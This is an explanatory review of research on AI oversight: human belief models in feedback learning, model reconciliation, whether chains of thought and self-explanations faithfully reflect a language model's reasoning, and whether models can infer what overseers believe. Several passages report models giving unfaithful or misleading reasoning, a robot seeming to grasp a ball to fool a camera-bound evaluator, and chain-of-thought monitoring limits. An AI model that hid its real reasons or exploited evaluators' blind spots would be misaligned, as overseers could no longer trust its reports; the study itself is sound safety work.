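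The system finds the bottlenecks in every model the person might have and tries to visit them all. If it can't, it first asks about the ones no plan can reach, because it will have to settle those questions anyway. There may be infinitely many possible models, but bottlenecks depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the system therefore has a finite number of cases to check.

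In 4 × 4 grid worlds, the system asked an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the environment, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for a system that asked about every bottleneck. On 8 × 8 grids, it asked about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, but no fewer than the other system in the fourth. Computation on the larger grids also took more than five minutes. The team ran only three trials per configuration and left user studies for future work. If the set of possible models doesn't include the person's real beliefs, the system may never ask about what they care about.

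A system can also infer beliefs from what people do. In *MindHelper* (2026), a simulated robot watches people carry out tasks and steps in when a false belief or an unstated goal hinders them. When David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot brings it from the refrigerator. The robot doesn't mention false beliefs that don't hinder the task. That suits a household helper, but an overseer's false belief can do harm without hindering the overseer's task, as it did with the deleted logs.

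### Feedback on what people think they saw

Ratings depend on beliefs too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

A system that ignores the beliefs behind a person's feedback may mistake them for values. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a person wants an agent to reach a treasure quickly and judges part of a route by how they expect the rest to go. If the person prefers going left because they are wrong about the surroundings, a system that assumes they are right may infer that they value going left for its own sake.

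Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback with a human belief model, a formal description of what an evaluator believes the system did. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a robot grasps a ball. The true value of a trajectory ξ (everything that happened in one attempt) is

G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) × R(ω)

where λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly feature ω is present and R(ω) is how much the person values it. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a video, and gives the feedback

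G_O(o) = Σ ε_ω(o) × R(ω)

where ε_ω(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. The person's values are the same in both formulas, and only the features differ.

In the example of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, suppose the only features are grasping, which the person values at 10, and hovering near the ball, which they value at 0.

| What the robot does | Camera | What the evaluator believes | True value | Rating |
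|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the ball | front | grasping | 10 | 10 |
| Hovers in front of it | front | grasping | 0 | 10 |
| Hovers in front of it | side | hovering | 0 | 0 |

When the evaluator has only the front camera, a system that ignores the evaluator's beliefs would conclude that hovering is worth 10. A system that knows the evaluator mistook hovering for grasping would attribute the rating to grasping, so it could learn that grasping is worth 10 even if the robot had never managed it.

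But the front-camera ratings contain no information about the value of hovering, because the evaluator never thinks they are seeing it. The ratings would be the same whether hovering was worth 0, −50 or 1,000. The belief model prevents one wrong conclusion, but the system still has to guess what hovering is worth, and if it guesses badly it could still learn to hover. With the side camera, the system can learn that value from the ratings.

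### When feedback settles what people value

Lang and Forré call what remains unknown the ambiguity. Let R′ be a possible change in the person's values, Λ(R′) its effect on the true value of every trajectory, and E(R′) its effect on every rating. The ambiguity is then

{Λ(R′) : E(R′) = 0}

In other words, it is every change in true value that would leave all the ratings the same. With only the front camera, any change in the value of hovering would do this.

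A belief model is complete if the ambiguity contains only zero, so that feedback determines the true value of every trajectory. This holds if the real features of each possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes they see in the observations. For the robot hand, the front camera supplies only "grasping", and no multiple of that gives "hovering", but the side camera supplies the missing feature.

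Evaluators don't have to be right about every observation for a system to work out what they want. Suppose a code reviewer misses a security vulnerability because the code looks valid and safe. If they never notice any vulnerabilities, their feedback is compatible with liking them. But if they also rate code that is the same in every relevant respect, except that they notice the vulnerability, the difference between the two ratings shows how much they dislike it. The system can then correct the first rating, as long as it knows what the reviewer missed.

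Prior knowledge of what people could plausibly want can also remove ambiguity. In another example, a robot hand has to press a button on a 2 × 2 grid, and the evaluator sees the grid from below, so they can't tell the upper row from the lower. The ratings would therefore be the same if the evaluator liked presses in the upper row and disliked them in the lower one, because the two effects would cancel out. Prior knowledge that people don't care about the scene's orientation lets the system rule this out.

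Completeness is harder to achieve when a system is more capable than its evaluators. They can miss a problem many times, but they must recognise it in some observations. If evaluators never recognise a harmful feature of a plan, the system can't work out how much they would object to it, even with a perfect model of their beliefs, unless it knows something else about their values.

### Building a belief model

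Nobody has an exact list of the features people use or of what they believe about each one, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute belief model is good enough. A substitute covers the real model if, for any values the person might have, it can reproduce both the true value of every trajectory and the rating of every observation, even if it uses different features. If the substitute is also complete, the system can infer the true values without knowing the real belief model. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the real one but may leave more ambiguity.

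They propose building the substitute from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. When a foundation model reads a record of what happened, its internal activity forms a long list of numbers that can serve as features. The proposal has two stages:

1. Give a foundation model the observations in a way that reflects what the evaluator saw and understood. Learn a weight for each internal feature so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's ratings.
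2. Give a capable foundation model the full record of what happened, and apply the same weights to its internal features. The result estimates what the evaluator would have said if they had understood everything.

The approach depends on whether a linear formula can translate the model's internal features into the person's. Lang and Forré cite sparse autoencoders, tools that extract human-interpretable features from a model's internal activity, as evidence that this may be possible. But the same formula must also turn the features from stage 1 into the evaluator's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. They call this the most speculative part and suggest three ways to achieve it.

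The simplest approach is close to ordinary training from human feedback, except that while the reward model learns, it sees only what the evaluator saw, such as the front-camera video. This works only if the evaluator lacks information, not if they lack the skill to interpret it.

To imitate evaluators who lack skill, developers could prompt or fine-tune the model to think "like a typical human evaluator", but this may change what the model writes without changing its internal features. They could also use a less capable version of the model from partway through training, hoping it has the same blind spots as people, though its blind spots may well be different.

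### What the methods need to know

The methods ask for different things from people, but each requires a good deal of knowledge about them.

| Method | What the person provides | What the system must know about the person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | a goal, a plan and answers to questions | their beliefs about the starting state and the agent's actions | 25 small planning problems |
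| Expectation alignment | a reward function and answers to questions | their beliefs about the agent's actions, and how they expect it to choose | five kinds of grid world |
| Tulli and colleagues' method | a goal and answers to questions | a set of possible models that includes theirs | four kinds of grid world |
| Human belief models | ratings | the features they care about and believe they see, or a model that covers these | mathematical proofs and worked examples |

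The evidence for the first three methods comes from simulations in which the answers were always correct. The algorithms worked when their assumptions held, but the simulations didn't test whether people can answer the questions reliably or how many they would put up with. Lang and Forré ran no experiments, but they suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether training goes wrong where the theory predicts.

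The methods also differ in who applies them. With goal and expectation alignment, the agent interprets the instruction, so these methods work only if the agent is trying to do what the person wants. Developers could use a human belief model during training, before they can rely on the agent to cooperate, but they would still need a foundation model whose internal features represent what really happened.

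None of the methods corrects the person's mistake. The robot can deliver good tea and leave the person thinking that it can climb ladders, so their next instruction may rest on the same false belief. If the robot said "I can't climb ladders", the person might explain what they wanted from the top of the cupboard. When a false belief is easy to correct, a system could correct it before asking for new instructions. It could reserve inferring what people want for cases where the belief is hard to change or people have already given their feedback.

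## Can a language model give a true account of the model it acts on?

A household robot makes its plans from a planning model, a file that lists what the robot can do. The robot can use this file to tell its owner that it can't climb ladders, and a program can check any explanation against the file because the plans come from it too. A language model has no such file, so researchers have tried three substitutes: a separate planner that makes the decisions, the language model's own description of its reasoning, and a simpler model fitted to its behaviour from outside.

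### What the missing file would do

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that must decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic starts with a simple score. An abnormal heart trace (ECG) adds 1 point, raised troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points see the specialist.

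One patient over 65 has an abnormal ECG and scores 1.5. A raised troponin result then brings the score to 2.5. A physician who hasn't seen that result will find the decision puzzling, and only needs to be told that troponin is raised. The staff can also work out that age didn't change the decision, because the patient would have scored 2 without it.

The clinic later tries a chatbot, which recommends same-day review and gives plausible reasons. The physician asks what it would recommend if only the troponin result were normal instead of raised. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons use the same medical terms as the score, but no fixed rule connects them to its recommendation, so the staff can't check whether the recommendation follows from the reasons.

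### Letting a planner decide

The most reliable substitute is to have a conventional planner make the decision instead of the language model. The language model turns a person's request into a planning file, the planner finds the best plan, and the language model puts the planner's explanation into ordinary words. A minimally complete explanation (MCE) computed from that file is faithful to the planner, because it contains only facts that the planner used. But if the language model picked a plan first and then wrote a file in which that plan was optimal, the explanation would fit the file but would not show why the language model chose the plan.

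Errors can enter when the language model writes the file. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave GPT-4.1 mini a task description in English and a correct list of the available actions. It had to write the rest of the planning model: the objects, the starting state, the goal and, for some tasks, the quantity to optimise. The system accepted a file if it was well formed, a planner could solve it, and a second call to the language model, acting as a critic, judged that it matched the description. The language model had up to three attempts. The researchers then compared the results with reference files. These figures are for prompts that included one worked example:

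| Planning problems | Accepted | Match the reference | Accepted but don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium benchmark | 58% | 42% | 20% |
| AutoPlanBench (blocks, grippers, floor tiles) | 75% | 71% | 20% |
| AutoPlanBench (depots, logistics, satellites) | 48% | 65% | 2% |
| Problems with time or numerical quantities | 73% | 7% | 67% |

A file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly, so the last column overstates the errors. But in problems involving time or quantities, typical faults included a missing optimisation target and incomplete starting values, either of which can change which plan is best. The planner would then solve the wrong task, and a reconciling explanation would correctly justify the plan for that task even though it was the wrong plan for the intended one.

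The critic was not a reliable safeguard. When the researchers checked 24 files by hand, 3 of the 12 that the critic had accepted misdescribed the task, and 8 of the 12 that it had rejected were faithful. Runs with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also had high acceptance and uneven matches. An overseer who understands planning notation could read the file directly, because even the problems with time or quantities averaged only about 23 starting facts or values and fewer than two goals.

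Rosa and colleagues assumed that the list of actions was correct. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested whether language models could repair a faulty one, using 12 standard domains with deliberate errors in the preconditions and effects. In some runs the language models also saw test plans, some that should work and some that should fail at a particular step. They compared the language models with a symbolic program that looks for the smallest set of repairs that passes every test.

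| | Proposed repairs that were right | Errors found | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without test plans | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with test plans | 85% | 83% | 92% |

The symbolic program passed every test but found fewer than half of the errors. A planning model can therefore reproduce all the behaviour anyone has checked and still have the wrong preconditions, and explanations based on it would then give the wrong reasons. The language models found more of the errors because they could use the names of actions and facts as clues. But both of them failed 94% of the tests in one domain, Thoughtful. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest using a language model to rank the likely repairs and a symbolic program to guarantee that the result passes the tests.

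Language models are improving quickly at this task. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines the first two columns, the best model released in 2025 reached 0.53 and the best from 2026 reached 0.85, although the public test domains may have been in some models' training data. The planner's explanation must also keep its meaning when it is translated back into ordinary language.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

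When no planner makes the decision, the closest thing to an agent's model is the language model's own account, which can be its chain of thought or its answer when someone asks "why?"

The usual test of a chain of thought is to plant a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version in which researchers take questions that a language model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. They count how often the model switches to that answer, and in what share of those cases its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. A low share means that the chain of thought often omits what changed the answer.

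*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which language models often followed hints without mentioning them. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can answer "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?". At least one of the two chains of thought must support a false answer.

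*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews research which found that a chain of thought tends to be more faithful when the model can't do the task without it. On other tasks the chain of thought can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is a problem for scalable oversight because a more capable model can presumably do more tasks without written reasoning.

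Developers still find chains of thought useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, calls them a unique opportunity for safety. OpenAI says its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor, but warns that this may not last. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to avoid, where possible, training chains of thought to look nice.

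Monitoring, however, is less demanding than reconciliation, because a monitor needs only some sign of trouble, such as a stated plan to cheat. A reconciling explanation has to include the particular facts that made the agent prefer one plan to another, and a chain of thought can omit those facts without looking suspicious.

Training can make chains of thought more faithful, at least in the situations it covers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". They rewarded a chain of thought if a second language model could use it to predict what the first would have answered without the cue. To earn the reward, the chain of thought had to reveal the cue's influence when there was some and not suggest any when there was none. The training makes this influence visible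 but doesn't stop the model from deferring to the professor.

This raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of cues by 35 points. For ordinary variations on a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", prediction accuracy improved by only 2 points. The training did not help with cues against an answer rather than for one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns more generally that each measure of faithfulness is tied to particular tasks, and that a gain on one may not transfer to another.

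### Naming the smallest change

To produce an MCE about itself, a language model would have to identify which facts its own decisions depend on. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can name the smallest change to a case that would alter its answer, which is a closely related ability.

In one task, seven language models judged whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each model then had to revise the description so that its own answer would change. The researchers collected each model's answer for all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew the smallest revision that would change that model's answer.

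Without further instructions, the models nearly always named a change that worked but was far too large. OpenAI's o3 always named a change that worked, but in 46% of the cases where it had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it described the largest house possible. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually named one too small to alter the answer. In a similar task about people's incomes, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% with that request. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest working change 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

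The reasoning models seemed to lack any way of predicting their own answers. In 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never tried to predict them, and often treated the decision as if some other system had made it. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since the reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time when asked which of four houses was closest to a given one.

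If the change given in a reconciling explanation is too large, the overseer will have trouble picking out the decisive fact from the irrelevant ones. The explanation also fails if the change is too small, because the overseer would then believe that something matters when it doesn't, or doesn't matter enough to affect the decision.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reported more favourable results with text. Ten models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to change their own answers. The share of edits that worked was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. The edits generally stayed close to the original, but the researchers could not establish the smallest possible edit for free text.

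One version of the prompt had the model first identify the main evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages people marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. These explanations would have looked better to an overseer, but they described the model's behaviour less well. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

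### Predicting answers in new cases

An explanation can be useful without being minimal. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without seeing the model's explanation of its first answer and then with it.

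The measure is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ is their accuracy with them. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

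The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These substitutes helped less. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the others. A language model's account of itself therefore contains some information that other models' explanations lack, but most of its predictive value comes from reasons that another capable model would have given for the same answer.

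Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An overseer who had added that principle to their model of GPT-5.2 would have wrongly predicted that it would drive on again.

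Explanations were least informative on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, and most informative on diabetes cases, where it was 43%. Part of the shortfall is because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this was not the main cause. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 78%, but the actual gain was 36%. The study covered only situations where the models had no clear reason to misreport their reasoning.

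Other language models made these predictions, and people may benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language-model judge, about 15 for a stronger one, and only 2 for people, although the people saw only a subset of the explanations. Participants' notes suggest why people gained so little: explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

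### Fitting a model from outside

Researchers can also build an explicit model of an opaque system by observing what it does. LIME, a widely used method, imitates the system near a single decision with a simple formula, which shows the factors that influence the answer in similar cases. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues describe LIME as a special case of reconciliation, in which the person starts with an empty model and a program generates a simplified version of the agent's model for each decision.

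Despite its name, the method that Sreedharan and colleagues propose in that paper still needs an agent's model. It replaces the overseer's model with a predictor of what people will find puzzling, and takes its messages from a robot's model that it already has. In their user study, a warehouse robot made a detour to an inspection station because it was carrying a fragile box. A predictor trained on the judgements of 38 people was about 94% accurate.

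It also found that one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at that station, was enough to explain the detour. People could work out that the box must be fragile, so this explanation was shorter than the MCE. The method thus infers how people respond to facts about the agent, but it can't supply those facts without the agent's model.

Another approach describes an opaque system in concepts that people already use. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, by Sreedharan and colleagues, has a chapter on building a planning model that holds only near the decision being explained. The method uses sample trials to identify the relevant facts, and gives a level of confidence with the explanation. For example, if a player of the video game Montezuma's Revenge asked why a character couldn't make a certain jump, a program could try the jump in many similar situations and might find that it fails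 whenever an enemy is close. This recovers a small part of a planning model, if the program can rerun the situation often enough and people have a word for the concept that matters.

Pafla and colleagues object that people may mistake the concepts in a fitted model for the system's own. A formula fitted to the clinic's chatbot might contain weights for age and troponin only because researchers chose those factors. If the nurse's wording of the notes also affected the chatbot's output, the formula would not show it.

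Interpretability research avoids some of this problem by examining a network's internal activity directly. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are classifiers that read this activity, to predict whether a language model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a monitor that read the entire chain of thought. After the reasoning was complete, they outperformed the monitor. The network's activity therefore contained information that the monitor could not get from the text. But a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, such as whether the model is using a hint. To build the model an agent acts on this way, they would need to know what to look for.

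Interpretability tools have been less successful at explaining behaviour in general. *Would this change your answer?* tests explanations by changing the input and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, interpretability tools did no better on this test than the transcript alone.

### Which tasks have a usable agent's model

Reconciliation has a sound basis when a planner or an explicit rule makes the decision, as it could in scheduling, deliveries or the clinic's original score. Somebody still has to check that the planning file describes the right task. They need to check the list of actions only once, but the starting state and goal can change with every request.

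Researchers can also build a usable agent's model when a language model makes the same narrow decision repeatedly. With the 1,600 houses, they could record every answer and search the record for the smallest change that would alter an answer, which the language models themselves usually failed to find. Such a record contains the model's decisions but not how it reached them, and it applies only to that version of the model and roughly that wording of the question. Recording every answer also quickly becomes impractical, because a task with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible cases.

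No agent's model of this quality exists for open-ended work such as software engineering or research. When the coding agent cites the billing software as its reason for rewriting a working function, the overseer can check whether the software depends on the function, but not whether this was the agent's reason. The agent might have rewritten the function to make it faster and found the billing software afterwards.

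That may not matter much for a decision about one plan. Whether the rewrite is a good idea depends mostly on facts about the code, which the overseer can check without knowing how the agent reasoned. But the overseer can't look up the agent's goals and costs anywhere outside the agent. If the agent says that speed is not one of its goals, the overseer has only the agent's account and past behaviour to go on.

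## Can a language model work out what its overseer believes?

Even a language model that could describe its reasoning perfectly would have to choose which facts to tell the overseer, and the right choice depends on what the overseer already believes. The 2017 method assumes those beliefs are known. Later planners work from a list of possible beliefs, and newer systems use a language model to guess them from what a person says. These guesses are fairly good when a person's question reveals a mistaken belief that the system can check against a record. They are much less reliable in live conversation, where people leave most of their reasoning unsaid.

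### One explanation for many possible overseers

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a robot that knows roughly where its commander might be mistaken. In the damaged building, the commander may be wrong about two paths, about whether the robot can use its hand, and about whether clearing rubble takes a hand. Each of these four facts may or may not be in the commander's model, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. A conformant explanation is a single set of updates that makes the robot's plan optimal in all 16.

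Checking each model separately soon becomes slow, because every extra doubtful fact doubles the number of models. The program instead builds two extreme models. In the easiest, every doubtful fact that would help is true and every doubtful obstacle is absent, and in the hardest, the reverse is true. Any plan that works for some possible overseer also works in the easiest model, so if the robot's plan is optimal there, no possible overseer can think of a better one. If the plan also works in the hardest model, it works in all of them. With 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds, while computing a separate explanation for each took 936 seconds.

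This makes the explanation longer. In the rubble example, it contains three updates, including one the commander already knew, that clearing rubble requires a hand. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant facts can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

A system could also accept an explanation that works for most of the possible models. Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation's robustness as the total probability of the models in which it is valid. If all 16 models are equally likely and an explanation works in 12, its robustness is 0.75, while a conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. But these probabilities cover only the models on the list, so an explanation with a robustness of 1 can still fail if the commander's real mistake is one that no listed model includes, such as a mistake about the robot's battery.

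The same method can explain one plan to several people. It treats facts that everyone believes as certain and facts that only some believe as uncertain. In one example, a robot has to meet a teammate inside the building while a commander watches from outside. The program finds three updates that justify the plan to both, although only the teammate needs to hear that a particular path is clear. People who have to approve a plan together may prefer one shared explanation to separate ones, which could leave them with different beliefs about the robot.

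### Asking before explaining

The robot can shorten its explanation by asking what the commander already knows. One of the Rover test problems shows the trade-off:

| Method | Questions | Updates | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation for every possible model | 0 | 4 | 103 |
| Search for the best mix of questions and updates | 1 | 3 | 253 |
| Stop at the first explanation that works | 1 | 4 | 4 |

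Here, asking the person one question leaves them with one fewer update to make, but it more than doubles the computing time. In the fastest method, the system guesses what the person believes, builds an explanation on those guesses, and then asks the person whether the guesses are right.

To decide whether a question is worth asking, the program scores it as

shorter follow-up + γ × longer follow-up

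where the follow-ups are what the robot would still have to communicate after each possible answer. Suppose that "yes" would leave nothing to explain and "no" would leave three updates. With γ = 1, the question scores 3, no better than giving the three updates straight away. With γ = 0.4, the value in the experiments, it scores 1.2, so the robot asks. A low γ therefore favours questions that might end the conversation early.

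The search that could ask questions gave a shorter explanation in only 7 of the 15 test problems, and by only one update each time. It asked up to three questions. The answers came from a stored copy of the simulated person's model, and the researchers had made sure that this model was on the robot's list.

The wording of the questions also matters. In one exchange, the robot asks "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?", and when the commander says yes, the robot has nothing more to explain. But a commander who didn't know would learn it from the question, which takes as much attention as stating the fact. An overseer may also say yes to avoid looking uninformed.

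### Degrees of belief

People are often unsure, rather than right or wrong. Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, give the agent and the person each a probability for every fact, along with rules that connect the facts. The program compares the most likely scenario in which a claim is true with the most likely one in which it is false. If the agent and the person favour opposite answers, the program looks for the lowest-cost updates that would change the person's answer to match the agent's.

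Suppose the claim is that the grass is wet. The agent thinks rain and a running sprinkler each have a probability of 0.7, and that either would wet the grass. Its most likely wet scenario has both, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and its only dry scenario has neither, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The person puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and doesn't know about the sprinkler, so for them wet grass has a probability of 0.3 and dry grass 0.7. The agent could raise the person's estimate of rain to 0.7, which is one update, or tell them that the sprinkler is probably on and that it wets the grass, which is two. If all updates are weighted equally, the program chooses to update the rain estimate because that takes fewer updates.

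Tang and colleagues prove that a person will lean towards a claim, or be neutral about it, exactly when some chain of reasons for it contains only facts they consider at least 50% likely. The program can therefore ignore any change in probability that doesn't cross 50%. In one test with 20 facts and 10 rules, this cut the average search time from 4.4 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

With 1,000 facts and 500 rules, the program needed less than half a second and about one update to convince a simulated person that a claim was true. Convincing them that a claim was false was much harder, because the explanation had to break every chain of reasons supporting the claim. The exact search usually failed to finish within ten minutes. An approximate search took between 1 and 19 seconds on average and produced explanations with dozens of updates. An agent would face this harder task if it had to persuade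 an overseer that each of the many ways a plan could go wrong was unlikely.

The team also estimated how much effort each kind of update takes. They showed people pairs of explanations from a warehouse agent, asked which was clearer, and analysed 100 participants' answers. Adding a fact had the lowest estimated effort (0.87), followed by changing a probability (0.98), adding a rule (1.02) and dropping a rule (1.15). People seem to find it somewhat easier to learn something new than to give up a belief, though the team measured which explanations people preferred, not what they learned.

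The method represents a person who is unsure about the rain, but the program receives that person's probabilities as an input, so it doesn't represent an agent that is unsure about the person. Tang and colleagues leave the problem of learning those probabilities from feedback to future work.

### Working backwards from a question

A question often shows what the asker believes. Someone who asks a robot "Why can't you pick up the purple mug?" must think that the robot can see a purple mug and knows how to pick it up. Besch and colleagues use this in their wheelchair-mounted robot arm, which starts with no model of its user. Its inputs are the user's question and records of the types of object the robot knows, the objects it has located, and the actions it can perform, with their preconditions. A small language model, Mistral Small 3.2, first checks that the robot knows the type of object in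 question. It then checks whether the robot can already perform the action. If so, the answer is that nothing is wrong. If not, it looks for an object the robot can't see or an unmet precondition. If it finds neither, the explanation is that the robot hasn't learned the action.

The language model's main job is to match the user's words to the robot's records, for example by recognising that a "greenish cup" is the object recorded as a green mug. In an early trial, it treated a green apple in view as evidence that the robot could see a greenish mug.

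The user can then correct the robot, for instance about whether a drawer is open. If the robot can't see an object, a version of the model that reads images looks for it in the camera picture and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the system trusts the user and adds the object to its records. The suggestions for finding missing objects were right 78% of the time in 16 recorded situations, each run three times. Trusting the user makes sense when the user can see the drawer, but it would be risky with an overseer who knows less about the task than the system.

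Moorman and colleagues' system starts from an interruption instead of a question, but it also uses a list of facts that the person and the robot have already established together. After one side updates its model, the dialogue continues until both are satisfied. The paper has no accuracy figures to compare with those of Besch and colleagues.

Both systems depend on the person speaking up. The overseer in the deleted-logs example doesn't ask anything, because the quick action looks fine to them. To help them, a system would have to detect a false belief they haven't expressed.

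### Puzzles about belief

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe "theory of mind". They often test it in children with a false-belief task. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave, and then sees the object moved. The child passes by saying that the person will look for the object where they left it.

Language models can take written versions of this test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which a research assistant wrote 40 new stories so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. The same overview reports that small changes to such stories made the older GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. When the researcher made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still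 answered as if the person expected chocolate.

Newer models would probably not make that mistake, but a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can work out what its overseer believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet, and so probably in most models' training data. The stories also contain everything needed to work out the belief, whereas an overseer doesn't supply a list of what they have and haven't seen.

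A model may fail to act on its partner's beliefs even when it is told what they are. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested language models on household tasks in which the partners had different information. Supplying the partner's beliefs raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 55% to 75%. The smaller Qwen-4B answered every question about the supplied beliefs correctly but completed only 20% of the corresponding tasks.

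*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tests separately whether a model can use information about someone's beliefs and whether it can find that information out. Players had to persuade someone by choosing which information to disclose. When they were told what their target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than people. When they had to ask, it did worse than people. Explaining a plan to an unfamiliar overseer is more like the second version, because the model has to find out what the overseer believes.

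The same research group's follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), replaced the scripted opponent with people. Language models were more persuasive than human persuaders, whether or not the models could read the other side's beliefs. A model can therefore win agreement without working out what someone thinks, so an overseer's acceptance of an explanation doesn't show that the model understood the overseer.

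### Tracking beliefs in live collaboration

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested belief tracking in recordings of real teamwork. A director with an incomplete map gave instructions over an audio link to a searcher moving through a building. Three language models read transcripts of six conversations, totaling 1,142 utterances. After each utterance, they noted what each person believed, what each thought the other believed, and what each intended to do. Two people did the same from the transcripts alone, then again with video from the searcher's head camera. Their second set of notes provided the reference answers.

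A language model then acted as judge and counted the differences from the reference:

| Annotator | Unsupported beliefs | Contradictory beliefs | Missed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 645 | 181 | 394 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,510 | 931 | 930 |
| Gemma | 446 | 813 | 1 |
| People | 233 | 958 | 383 |

An unsupported belief is one the annotator added without evidence, such as a plausible goal that nothing in the conversation or video confirms. All three language models added more of these than people did. The models made most of their mistakes where the speakers referred to locations or stumbled over their words. People also did badly without the video, so some of the errors come from missing information rather than poor inference.

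The counts are rough because the judge was often wrong. When the researchers checked one conversation by hand, only 52% of the errors the judge flagged in the people's notes were real, compared with 73% to 88% for the language models. The table probably makes people look worse than they were. Each language model also judged its own notes. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz didn't test any of them with the video.

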